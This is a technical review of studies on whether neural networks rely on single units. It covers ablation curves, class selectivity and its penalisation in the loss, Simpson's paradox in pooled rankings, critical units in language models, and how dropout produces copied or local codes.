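The highest correlation between the area under the ablation curve and test accuracy, a rank correlation of 0.914, comes from a sweep of 96 training settings on CIFAR-10, with two networks for each setting. Morcos and colleagues then repeatedly drew 48 of the settings at random and picked the one with the largest area. This setting had the highest test accuracy of the 48 in 13% of draws, one of the five highest in 83% and one of the ten highest in 98%, compared with about 2%, 10% and 21% for a random pick. On average,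 its test accuracy was within about one percentage point of the best. Since the method needs no held-out data, it could be useful where labelled examples are scarce.

The sweep varied only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples used in each training step). Both settings change how noisy gradient descent is. More noise could improve generalisation and also make a network robust to ablation, without the robustness itself helping generalisation. In that case, the area would still be a good guide for choosing a learning rate, but training a network to withstand ablation might not help it on new data. The sweep did not vary weight decay, so we cannot infer from the 0.914 whether changing weight decay would change reliance and generalisation together.

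The area under a curve also depends on where the curve starts. A network that trained badly starts at low accuracy and gets a small area even if removing units lowers its accuracy only slightly. Morcos and colleagues normalised the area, but unless the normalisation fully removes this difference, part of the correlation could reflect how well the networks trained at each setting.

### Batch normalisation and selective units

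Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation to change how much a network relies on single directions while keeping the data the same. They trained four CIFAR-10 networks with it and four without. The networks with batch normalisation were consistently and substantially more robust to ablation, and their feature maps had lower class selectivity and higher mutual information.

Dead feature maps may explain part of the difference. The networks without batch normalisation contained some of these maps, which carry no information, so they relied entirely on the remaining maps. If batch normalisation results in fewer dead maps, it raises the average information per map and gives the network more spare capacity, regardless of its effect on selectivity.

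Morcos and colleagues tested whether a trained network depends more on its selective units. They removed one unit at a time, recorded how much the test loss rose, and compared this with the unit's selectivity. In the MNIST perceptron the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted a unit's importance. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps did less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, removing highly selective maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Mutual information was also a poor predictor of importance in general, although the two were somewhat related in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 networks.

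Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units may harm performance, and that people who study a network through its most selective units may be misled. Their measurements support a narrower claim, that a unit's class selectivity did not predict how much the overall loss depended on it in these networks. They never compared the generalisation of networks that differed only in selectivity. Batch normalisation changes how a network trains in many ways, so the lower selectivity of networks trained with it could be a side effect of whatever makes them more robust. The correlations for single units come from ablating trained networks, so they don't show whether learning fewer selective units would have been better. Leavitt and Morcos later tested this by adding a selectivity term to the loss. They also report that Kanda and colleagues (2020) replicated the finding that generalisation has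 a negative relationship with class selectivity or none at all, but that evidence is also correlational.

The index also measures selectivity only for classes. A unit that responds to vertical edges in every kind of photograph has a class selectivity near zero, although it is highly selective for that feature. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured feature selectivity and that their results might not apply to it.

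### Damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues replied in the same year that overall accuracy was the wrong measure of a selective unit's effect. They trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then removed single units and recorded how the accuracy for each class changed.

The unit for beds, whose removal lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels but by only 0.2 points overall, was not unusual. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing one that responded to trade signs on a white background made the network worse at recognising ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. In the fifth convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places, more than half of the units, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at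 least one class by over 10 points. Yet in the three convolutional layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

Both sets of results can hold because damage to one class barely changes an average over 365 classes. Removing a unit lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points if it reduces accuracy to zero on one class and leaves the others unchanged, but by one point if it lowers accuracy by one point on every class. Specialised units therefore rank low on overall damage even when one class depends on them. For the bed unit, youth hostels and bedrooms together account for about 0.1 of the 0.2 points lost. Accuracy on some classes also rises slightly when a unit is removed, which hides more of the damage in the average.

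This arithmetic explains the ImageNet result of Morcos and colleagues better than their CIFAR-10 result. One ImageNet class makes up a thousandth of the average, but one CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth, so heavy damage to a single CIFAR-10 class should be clearly visible in the average. The negative correlation in the early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks therefore needs another explanation. Early layers may detect simple patterns needed to recognise every class, which would make the units that detect them both unselective and important.

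Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy. But it also did more damage to the class that suffered most, and they described class selectivity as a good predictor of a unit's importance to individual classes. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), a review of both papers, however, calls the correlation between selectivity and the change in that class's accuracy significant but relatively weak, at about −0.22 (negative because a loss of accuracy counts as a negative change). A rank correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the ranks. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many others were unimportant.

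The loss on the worst-hit class is also a noisy measure. Places has 200 validation images per class, so a loss of 10 points means 20 images, and picking the worst of 365 classes will always include some losses due to chance. But chance can't be the main explanation. Zhou and colleagues found smaller worst-class losses when they removed random directions instead of units. They also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class its removal would hurt most. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

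Their experiments also show that a network can come to depend less on single units without generalising any better. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet reduced the worst-class losses in all the convolutional layers, as Morcos and colleagues had seen, but the network's accuracy on new images stayed about the same. Dropping out half of the feature maps in the fifth layer reduced that layer's worst-class losses much further and made the network 2% less accurate.

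### Comparing units within one layer

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found a different problem with the correlations between selectivity and importance: they pool units from different layers. Amjad and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and on CIFAR-10. They used ReLU and sigmoid units and several kinds of regularisation, and averaged each result over 35 or 50 networks. They treated each unit as simply on or off and measured two main quantities. One was the mutual information between the unit and the class. The other was a version of class selectivity based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

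$$\max_y\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(T \mid Y=y)\ \|\ P(T)\big),$$

where $T$ is the state of the unit and $Y$ the class. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for exactly one class has a selectivity of $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits but carries only 0.47 bits of mutual information. A unit that is on for five of the classes scores 1 bit on both measures.

They then ranked the units by these measures and removed them cumulatively. When they ranked all the units of an MNIST network together, removing the least informative units first did more harm than removing units at random. The effect was mild in networks trained with weight decay and severe in those trained with dropout. Taken at face value, this would mean that informative units are less important, as Morcos and colleagues had found.

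The order reversed when Amjad and colleagues ranked units within each layer separately. In ReLU networks, removing a layer's most informative or most selective units generally did more harm than removing units at random, and removing its least informative units did less. In one of the exceptions, the second layer of a FashionMNIST network, removing the least selective units also did more harm than removing units at random.

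The reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship holds within every group but changes direction when the groups are pooled. Take a network with two units in each of two layers:

| Unit | Information about the class (bits) | Loss of accuracy when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit A | 0.1 | 5 |
| Layer 1, unit B | 0.2 | 6 |
| Layer 2, unit C | 0.7 | 1 |
| Layer 2, unit D | 0.8 | 2 |

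In each layer, removing the more informative unit does more damage, but across all four units the rank correlation between information and damage is −0.6. Real networks resemble this example because units in deeper layers tend to be more informative about the class but also more redundant, so removing them does less damage. In the MNIST networks trained with dropout, most units in the first layer carried less information than any unit in the second. Removing units by a pooled ranking, least informative first, therefore eliminated most of the first layer before any of the second.

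This is not enough to fully dismiss the CIFAR-10 result, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately and still found a negative relationship in the early layers. Batch normalisation may explain the disagreement. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found that their own positive relationship became weak in networks with batch normalisation, as it did with sigmoid units. The two groups also used different architectures and kinds of ablation, so the cause is still unclear.

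Amjad and colleagues give an example in which any ranking of single units fails. Suppose there are two classes and two on-off units, and the class is 1 exactly when only one unit is on. Each unit alone carries no information about the class, but together they determine it. The opposite problem appeared in the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks. They had to remove about 250 of its 500 units before the network could no longer classify anything, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance.

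### A larger test, and newer models

The closest thing to a larger test of the link between robustness and generalisation removes weights instead of units. Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained 324 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found the smallest fraction of weights each could keep without its training loss rising by more than a tenth. They compared this fraction with the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error, using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of network pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Networks that could lose more of their weights had smaller gaps, with a $\tau$ of 0.65 when the smallest weights were removed first and 0.58 when weights were removed at random.

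Those figures pool networks that differ in several settings at once. Kuhn and colleagues also calculated $\tau$ for networks that differed in only one setting:

| Setting that varies | Smallest weights removed first | Random weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout rate | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Depth | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Width | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Data augmentation | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Weight decay | 0.00 | 0.04 |

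The strong relationship comes mostly from networks with different dropout rates. Dropout trains a network to cope with missing units and also reduces overfitting, so it would produce such a correlation even if robustness did not improve generalisation. Among networks that differed only in weight decay, the correlation was practically zero. Kuhn and colleagues also ran a statistical test meant to separate direct causes from correlates, and it gave relatively little support for a direct causal link. The 0.914 correlation that Morcos and colleagues reported therefore looks less general, since it also came from varying only a couple of settings.

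No study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have directly retested that correlation. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) still lists the 2018 papers by Morcos and by Zhou among the three studies closest to its own. Researchers studying large models have recently looked instead for particular units that a model cannot function without.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found such units in all 21 language models they examined. They added noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and set the top-ranked units to zero one after another until the model broke down, which took between 3 and 45 units. Llama-3.2-1B broke down after four. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, rose from 17.9 to at most 18.5 when they removed any one of the four,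 to at most 24.9 when they removed any three, and to about 1.6 million when they removed all four.

Most of these critical units are in the down-projection, the step that writes a feed-forward layer's result back into the model's main activation vector, so they are not hidden units in the usual sense. Removing units from the hidden part of the feed-forward layers did much less damage. In the smallest Qwen2.5 model, removing the 1,000 top-ranked units there raised perplexity only from 18 to 43.

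These models perform well despite their extreme dependence on a few units. Qin and colleagues did not compare models that generalise well with models that generalise badly, so their result doesn't contradict the correlations in small image classifiers. But they did find a kind of reliance that random ablation barely detects. Removing a random tenth of the units has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of removing all four critical ones. In the models they tested, random removal therefore did only gradual harm, much as it would in a network with no critical units.

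Other recent studies support Zhou and colleagues' finding that specialised units contribute to specific tasks. In an audio model described in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), silencing 26 units that respond to both classical music and jazz affected the recognition of individual genres, while silencing random units had no effect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy in a task domain falls more when the units associated with that domain are removed than when those associated with another domain are removed.

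The language-model result also held whether an ablated unit was set to zero, to its average, or to the activation it would have on an alternative input. Testing several values is useful because zero is arbitrary, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and the choice can change how much damage appears. Unlike Morcos and colleagues, Amjad and colleagues found a few cases in which using the average did slightly less harm than using zero.

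Studies of selectivity for simple features give different results from studies of selectivity for classes. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Ukita (2018) found that convolutional networks with more units selective for the orientation of edges generalised better, and that removing the most orientation-selective units hurt accuracy more than removing less selective ones. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) looked for information about orientation in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They showed striped patterns at 36 angles to models trained in five different ways, and tested at each depth whether similar angles produced similar activations. The DINO models, which work well on new tasks without fine-tuning, kept this structure until about 60% of the way through the network, while AIMv2 lost it after about 10%. But in MAE, which does poorly on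 new tasks without fine-tuning, the structure was still getting stronger at the final layer. So models that keep more information about orientation do not always perform better, and a comparison of a few model families cannot show that keeping this information improves performance.

Selectivity also changes unevenly across units as models get larger and better. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) matched units whose activations follow the same pattern in independently trained models, using language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. The number of matched units grew roughly as the total number of units to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls to about 40% of what it was. The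 matched units became more selective with size, while the growing majority of other units remained less selective. Most studies report selectivity as an average over the whole network, which would hide this split.

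## What happens when class selectivity itself is penalised or rewarded?

Ablation cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units, because the rest of the network has already adapted to the units it has. Testing this requires training networks that differ in selectivity and comparing their accuracy. Using batch normalisation to vary selectivity changes too many other things, so Leavitt and Morcos added a selectivity term to the loss.

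### A selectivity term in the loss

The class selectivity index is differentiable, so gradient descent can push it up or down like any other part of the loss. Leavitt and Morcos trained their networks to minimise

$$-\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}, \qquad \mu_{SI} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{U_l}\sum_{u=1}^{U_l} SI_{u,l},$$

where $SI_{u,l}$ is the index of unit $u$ in layer $l$, $U_l$ is the number of units in that layer and $L$ is the number of layers. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewards it.

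The formula averages the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, because deeper layers have more units and would otherwise dominate. If a layer of 64 units has an average index of 0.2 and a layer of 512 units has an average of 0.6, then $\mu_{SI}$ is 0.4, whereas an average over all 576 units would be 0.56. The output layer is exempt because it has to be selective for classes.

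Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks from different random seeds for each value of $\alpha$. They used three convolutional designs, training ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) and both ResNet-20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

### Less selectivity cost little, and more was harmful

| Network and data | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy (points) |
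|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold (0.35 to 0.22) | +2.0 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold (0.35 to 0.12) | no significant change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 20-fold | about −2 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold (0.35 to 0.03) | about −1 |

In ResNet-18, every penalty from $\alpha=-0.1$ to $\alpha=-2.5$ improved test accuracy. The best result was 53.6% at $\alpha=-1$, compared with 51.6% without the penalty. Beyond $\alpha=-3.5$, accuracy fell increasingly far below the unpenalised level. The penalty did not improve accuracy in the two CIFAR-10 networks, but it could remove most of their class selectivity with little loss of accuracy.

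Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all three designs, even at the smallest coefficient tested, $\alpha=0.1$. ResNet-20's accuracy had dropped 5 points by $\alpha=0.7$, and ResNet-18's fell to about 25% at $\alpha=5$.

Leavitt and Morcos tested two trivial explanations for this damage. The first was dead units, which became common in ResNet-20 as the reward grew. Switching to leaky ReLUs, which keep a small slope for negative inputs, eliminated the dead units, but accuracy still collapsed. The second was that units might reach a high selectivity index by responding weakly to only a few images of one class. However, most units in ResNet-20 still responded to over 80% of images at $\alpha=0.7$.

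### Did the selectivity move to other directions?

The penalty acts on individual units, so training could satisfy it by rotating the code. Each unit would then have a low selectivity index, but combinations of units would be as selective for class as individual units had been before. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways.

The first uses canonical correlation analysis, which matches linear combinations of units in one network with those in another. It gives a distance of zero if one layer's activations are just a rotation of the other's. For each penalty strength, it compares the distances among the 20 penalised networks (190 pairs) with the distances between these and the 20 unpenalised ones (400 pairs). If the penalty had only rotated the code, the two sets of distances should be about the same. The distances to unpenalised networks were larger at every penalty strength except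 $\alpha=-0.1$ in ResNet-18. This rules out a pure rotation, but training could still have rotated the class information and changed something else as well. The distance also does not show whether the difference is related to classes.

The second check was a search for the rotation of each layer that maximises its average selectivity. The rotation was fitted on validation images, and selectivity was then measured on test images. Because the selectivity index requires non-negative activations, the lowest value along each new direction was subtracted first. The maximised selectivity fell as the penalty grew, which suggests that selectivity had declined in general and not just along the axes of individual units.

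They call this figure an upper bound, but it is only the highest value that the search found. It is also an average over all the directions in a layer, so a low value doesn't rule out a few highly selective directions. If 10 of a layer's 512 directions were perfectly selective and the rest had an index of 0, the average would be only 0.02.

In the last two convolutional layers, the bound barely changed with the penalty. This makes sense because the output layer computes each class score as a linear combination of the last hidden layer's units, so an accurate network must have directions in that layer that separate the classes. Near the output, the penalty mostly moved class selectivity from individual units to other directions, which is the outcome the checks were meant to rule out. The evidence for a real reduction comes from earlier layers.

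Besides rotation, adding a constant to a unit's input can also lower the index without losing information. Suppose a unit's input sum is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 1 for its preferred class and 0 for everything else. After the ReLU, its index is 0.46. Adding 5 to the sum lowers the index to 0.09, because the averages are now about 6 and 5, but the unit separates the classes just as well and the next layer can subtract the constant. Neither check fully rules this out. The canonical correlation distance grows because the ReLU no longer cuts off the negative values, and subtracting the lowest of 10,000 activations raises the index only to about 0.12.

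Adding a constant to a unit's activations is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Leavitt and Morcos also measured precision, the share of a unit's most strongly activating images that belong to the most common class among them, and it fell under the penalty too. Adding a constant can't change precision, because precision depends only on how the images rank by activation.

### From "unnecessary" to "harmful"

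These experiments are good evidence that image classifiers of this kind don't need most of their class-selective units. The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim in Leavitt and Morcos's title, *Selectivity considered harmful*.

Accuracy improved with less selectivity in only one of the three designs. ResNet-18 gained two points on Tiny ImageNet, but any regulariser that reduces overfitting might have done the same, and the experiment has no control that reduces overfitting by the same amount while leaving selectivity alone. Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers still improved accuracy, but penalising it in only the last three added less than half a point at best, and lowered accuracy in ResNet-20. If class-selective units do any harm, they seem to do it mainly in the early layers.

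Rewarding selectivity consistently causes large drops in accuracy, but forcing units to be selective is different from letting them become selective because it helps. The reward applies to every hidden unit, including those in the first layers, which respond to small patches of the image. An edge detector that helps to recognise all 200 classes has a low selectivity index, so the reward pushes training to replace it with something less useful. Accuracy could then fall because the network loses its shared features, even if class-selective units do no harm themselves. However, this can't easily explain why rewarding selectivity in only the last three layers, where one might expect it to help, also reduced accuracy immediately.

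The results also do not conflict with Ukita's finding that units selective for edge orientation are important, because the index does not measure selectivity for simple features.

### Corrupted images and adversarial attacks

In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) took networks trained with the same selectivity term and tested them on altered images. Some images had ordinary corruptions, such as noise or changes in brightness and contrast. Others had adversarial perturbations, which are small pixel changes that an attacker computes from the network's gradients to cause a mistake.

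Networks with lower selectivity were more accurate on corrupted images. At $\alpha=-2$, ResNet-18's average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity rose from 13.5% to 17%. Accuracy on clean images rose by no more than two points, so a general improvement in accuracy does not explain the whole gain. Accuracy improved on all 15 kinds of corruption for ResNet-18, 14 of 15 for ResNet-50, and 14 of 19 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

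Adversarial attacks gave the opposite result, with less selective networks being more vulnerable. This pattern was less regular among the most selective ResNet-20 networks, which were already inaccurate on clean images. Selectivity made no difference on a set of natural photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong.

Training methods that improve robustness also changed selectivity. AugMix, which mixes randomly altered versions of each image, lowered selectivity about as much as a penalty of $\alpha=-0.1$ or $-0.2$. Training on adversarial images raised selectivity, and stronger attacks raised it more. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that robustness and selectivity affect each other, but the evidence that robustness affects selectivity is less direct, because both training methods change more about a network than its robustness.

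The selectivity term also changed other properties of the networks, which could explain the trade-off. In networks with low selectivity, a small change in the input changed the output more. The early layers of these networks also had more dimensions, meaning that more independent directions were needed to account for 95% of the variation in their activations. An attacker therefore had more directions to exploit, and could also exploit units that responded more consistently to small changes in the image.

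These measurements make it harder to attribute the accuracy results to selectivity alone, because the penalty also changed the number of dimensions and the sensitivity to the input, and either could affect performance on new images. Still, whether more or less selectivity is better depends partly on the test, because a network that does better on clean and corrupted images can do worse under attack.

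### Class-selective units at the start of training

To learn why ordinary training produces so many class-selective units if networks can do without them, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in four successive modules of ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch (one pass through the training images), and the rise was visible after about 2,000 batches. It then fell within a few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

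Removing the most selective units from the early and middle modules also did more damage in the first epochs than later, although the trend was unclear in the second module. Even in those first epochs, removing random units did more damage. The selective units were more important than random ones only in the last module, where this held throughout training.

Ranadive and colleagues next applied the selectivity penalty to the first three modules, starting at different points in training. With $\alpha=-20$, networks penalised from the beginning learned significantly worse. Networks penalised from the end of the first epoch or later did almost as well as unpenalised ones, even though this coefficient is far beyond the range Leavitt and Morcos had found tolerable. The same was true of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 when the later penalty started at epoch 5. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs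 also reduced accuracy.

Ranadive and colleagues propose that a new network behaves almost like a linear one. Early and late layers have very similar activations in the first epochs, so the late layers could use crude class signals from the early ones as a shortcut, though they present this as speculation. In their account, the early layers develop other features as the network becomes less linear, and the class-selective units that remain are from that earlier phase. They say that how early selectivity helps training is still unknown.

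The paper describes the first epochs as a critical period, but one of its own experiments suggests that the damage from missing the early rise in selectivity is temporary. A network penalised for selectivity only during the first four epochs caught up by about epoch 20, while one penalised throughout had still not caught up after 60 epochs. The network seems to need some period of training without a strong penalty, but that period does not have to come first.

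The strength of the penalty raises another doubt. At $\alpha=-20$, an average index of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, about as much as the entire cross-entropy of a network guessing among 1,000 classes ($\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$). A term that large at the start could disrupt learning whatever it penalised. At $\alpha=-1$, Ranadive and colleagues saw little difference between networks penalised from the start, penalised from epoch 5 and not penalised at all. The milder penalty therefore did no harm on ImageNet, but it also brought no clear gain like the two points on Tiny ImageNet. (The comparison is imperfect, because they left the last module alone and ran these tests for only about 20 epochs.)

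### Penalising selectivity for features

In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from classes to features of any kind. They suspected that large models perform well partly because fewer of their units respond to only one feature. In the Pythia language models, switching off a unit for French raised the loss on French text less in larger models. But the same would happen if larger models had more French units to make up for the lost one.

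Their method needs no labels. It scores each activation $z$ by its squared distance from the unit's average, relative to the unit's usual variation:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2},$$

where $\bar z$ is the unit's average activation and $S^2$ its variance. A high score means that the unit is responding in a way that is rare for it, which is typical of a unit with one uncommon feature. (A unit for two unrelated features would also score high if both were rare.)

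Muting a class-selective unit during training can make it more selective. Suppose a unit's activation $z$ averages 1 but is 7 for cats. Adding a constant of −6 mutes the unit, so later layers receive 1 for cats. Those layers now lack the information about cats, so gradient descent pushes the value they receive back up, say to 2. Because the constant is fixed, $z$ rises to 8, and the unit becomes more selective for cats. Wang and colleagues instead send $-z+8$ to the later layers, which is also 1 when $z=7$. Raising this value to 2 requires $z$ to fall to 6, which makes the unit less selective.

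In tests on an image model, their method lowered the selectivity score and simple muting with a constant raised it. Their method improved performance only slightly. It raised the average score of BERT, a 2018 language model, on a standard set of language tests from 79.6 to 80.2, or 80.5 with tuning, and three sizes of the image model gained at most 0.3 points. Simple muting also raised BERT's score, to 79.8, and without tuning the two methods were within 0.1 points of each other on the image models. Since they change selectivity in opposite directions, most of the gain on images probably has a cause other than selectivity.

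Other results favour selective features. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to convert ordinary image features into selective ones, which each respond to fewer things. A linear classifier trained on correct labels for 100 ImageNet classes did slightly worse with the selective features (66.2%) than with the ordinary ones (66.8%). With 90% label noise, it reached 45.9% with the selective features and 34.4% with the ordinary ones.

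For language models, *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) reports a positive correlation between how selective a model's units are for single features and how well the model learns from human preferences. It proposes penalising correlations between activations to make units more selective. However, uncorrelated units don't have to be selective. For example, two on-off units that represent four equally common classes as 00, 01, 10 and 11 are uncorrelated, yet each responds to two classes.

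The matched units that Dravid and colleagues studied became more selective as models grew, including in the OPT and Qwen-2.5 families of language models. Wang and colleagues' premise that units become less selective with size therefore does not hold for every unit.

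## Does dropout spread information or copy it?

Dropout makes every unit unreliable during training but, unlike the selectivity penalty that Leavitt and Morcos used, does not act on selectivity directly. A network can adapt by copying a piece of information into several units that each carry it alone, or by spreading the information over a pattern of units that also carry other things. Both protect against the loss of a unit, but only copying leaves units that a person can interpret one at a time. Experiments seem to support both possibilities. Dropout in one layer of an image classifier left that layer with fewer interpretable units, while heavy dropout in small networks quadrupled the number of local codes.

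### The original case against copies

Srivastava and colleagues wanted dropout to prevent co-adaptation, in which units learn to fix each other's mistakes and stop being useful without their particular partners. They compare units to conspirators. Ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts. If each person fails to turn up 20% of the time, the big plot succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, while at least one of the ten small plots succeeds 98% of the time. In the same way, a unit trained with dropout has to be useful by itself or with a few others.

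Srivastava and colleagues did consider copying, and rejected it. They expected the units in a layer to keep doing different things, because repeating a message is a poor way to protect it from noise. Suppose a layer must pass on two yes-or-no facts, $a$ and $b$, and must survive the loss of any one unit. With copying this takes four units, two for each fact. Three units are enough if the third reports whether $a$ and $b$ agree, since any two of the three then determine the other. (The units could use an activation of 1 for "no" and 2 for "yes", so that a zero always means that dropout has silenced the unit.)

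The three-unit code is harder to decode, though. When dropout removes $a$, the next layer has to compute it from $b$ and the agreement unit, which no single unit can do from a weighted sum. With copies, the next layer only has to add them up. Copying is therefore inefficient as a code but easy for a network to use, so we can't tell from the communication argument what gradient descent will find.

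Srivastava and colleagues also compared what units learned with and without dropout. They trained two autoencoders (networks that learn to reproduce their input) on MNIST digits, each with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, and used a dropout rate of 0.5 in one of them. The two had similar reconstruction errors on test images. Individual units seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in the network trained with dropout, but nothing meaningful in the other. This was a judgement by eye on one pair of small networks, but it suggests that dropout can make single units easier to interpret.

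The activations also became sparser, although the loss had no term rewarding sparsity. The average activation fell from about 2.0 to about 0.7, and the distribution of activations went from a large hump well above zero to a sharp peak at zero. The peak is stronger evidence of sparsity than the lower average, since shrinking every activation by the same factor would also lower the average without making any unit inactive. One likely reason for the sparsity is that dropping an inactive unit changes nothing, so a unit that is active only when needed adds less noise. If "distributed" means that many units are active at once, dropout made this code less distributed.

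### Copies that last up to the training rate

Morcos and colleagues thought that a network with enough capacity might protect the information in one direction from dropout by copying it to several others. Training would encourage only as many copies as the dropout rate requires, so the network should be robust up to that rate but still rely heavily on single directions beyond it.

If an experimenter removes a random share $r$ of the units in a large layer, the chance of losing all $m$ copies of a piece of information is about $r^m$. To keep this chance at or below 1%, a network needs two copies at a dropout rate of 10%, three at 20% and four at 30%. With four copies, the chance is about 0.8% when 30% of the units are removed, but 41% when 80% are.

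To test this, Morcos and colleagues trained perceptrons on MNIST at dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using either the true labels or completely random ones. They then removed units cumulatively and tracked accuracy on the training data. All the networks lost very little accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks trained on random labels soon began to lose much more accuracy than those trained on true labels.

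Copying can account for this difference if memorised answers depend on more pieces of information. Suppose every piece has four copies, and compare an answer that needs one piece with an answer that needs ten:

| Share of units removed | Answer that needs one piece survives | Answer that needs ten pieces survives |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99% | 92% |
| 40% | 97% | 77% |
| 50% | 94% | 52% |
| 80% | 59% | 0.5% |

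Both columns have the same number of copies, but the second falls much sooner. A steep drop beyond the dropout rate used in training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network has made fewer copies. Copies also take up capacity that a network needs for memorising, which fits their finding that higher dropout rates slowed training and led to worse solutions when the labels were random.

The networks trained on true labels were about equally robust at all three dropout rates, which is harder to explain. If higher rates produce more copies, networks trained at 0.3 should be more robust than those trained at 0.1. With half of the units removed, an answer that needs one piece of information survives 75% of the time if there are two copies of it and 94% if there are four. Perhaps digits are so easy to recognise that a perceptron has plenty of redundancy anyway, and a little dropout adds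 nothing noticeable. The comparison included no network trained without dropout, so it can't show how much of the robustness came from dropout. It also measured only accuracy, so the presence of copies is inferred from the shape of the curves.

### Counting local codes in small networks

Gale and colleagues counted local units directly, using artificial data so that they could check each unit against every input. The inputs were 500 strings of 500 bits each, divided into ten classes. Each class had its own block of 50 bits, which were on in all its members, and about a third of the remaining bits were on at random. The network had one hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose activations lie between 0 and 1, and it had to output a different 50-bit pattern for each class, with half of the bits on.

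The data in this task make local codes easy to learn, because a unit can become one by having large weights on the block of one class. Gale and colleagues trained every network for 45,000 epochs, by which time all the networks classified every pattern correctly. They then counted the units that passed their disjointness test.

| Dropout rate | Networks trained | Mean number of local codes | Standard deviation | Range |
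|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 8–34 |
| 20% | 310 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 4–29 |
| 50% | 260 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 7–41 |
| 70% | 250 | 34.5 | 8.1 | 15–57 |
| 90% | 250 | 73.8 | 24.5 | 0–125 |

The number of local codes first falls as dropout increases, then rises, although Gale and colleagues summarise the pattern as a rough increase. With this many networks, the fall at 20% dropout is about six standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Over the range that engineers normally use, 20% to 50%, the mean number stays within about 13% of its value without dropout. The large increase comes only at 70% and 90%, and even at 90% at least one network had no local codes.

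Their explanation is that local codes resist noise. At a dropout rate of 20%, they argue, a fully distributed code loses 20% of its information every time, while a local code loses everything 20% of the time and is otherwise untouched. Duplicates would make the local code less likely to lose everything.

When dropout keeps each unit with probability 0.8, a single unit with an activation of 1 delivers 0.8 on average, and so do ten units that contribute 0.1 each. The variation around that average differs, and whether this matters depends on how the next layer reads the signal. A readout that requires all ten units works only 11% of the time, compared with 80% for one that depends on a single unit. But a readout that requires at least seven of the ten works 88% of the time, and one that requires at least five works 99% of the time.

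The output units in these networks take a weighted sum, which can tolerate partial losses, so the argument gives no general advantage to one local unit over ten units that share the job. Duplicating the local unit helps, because with four copies at least one survives 99.8% of the time. But that advantage comes from redundancy, which a pattern over shared units can also have.

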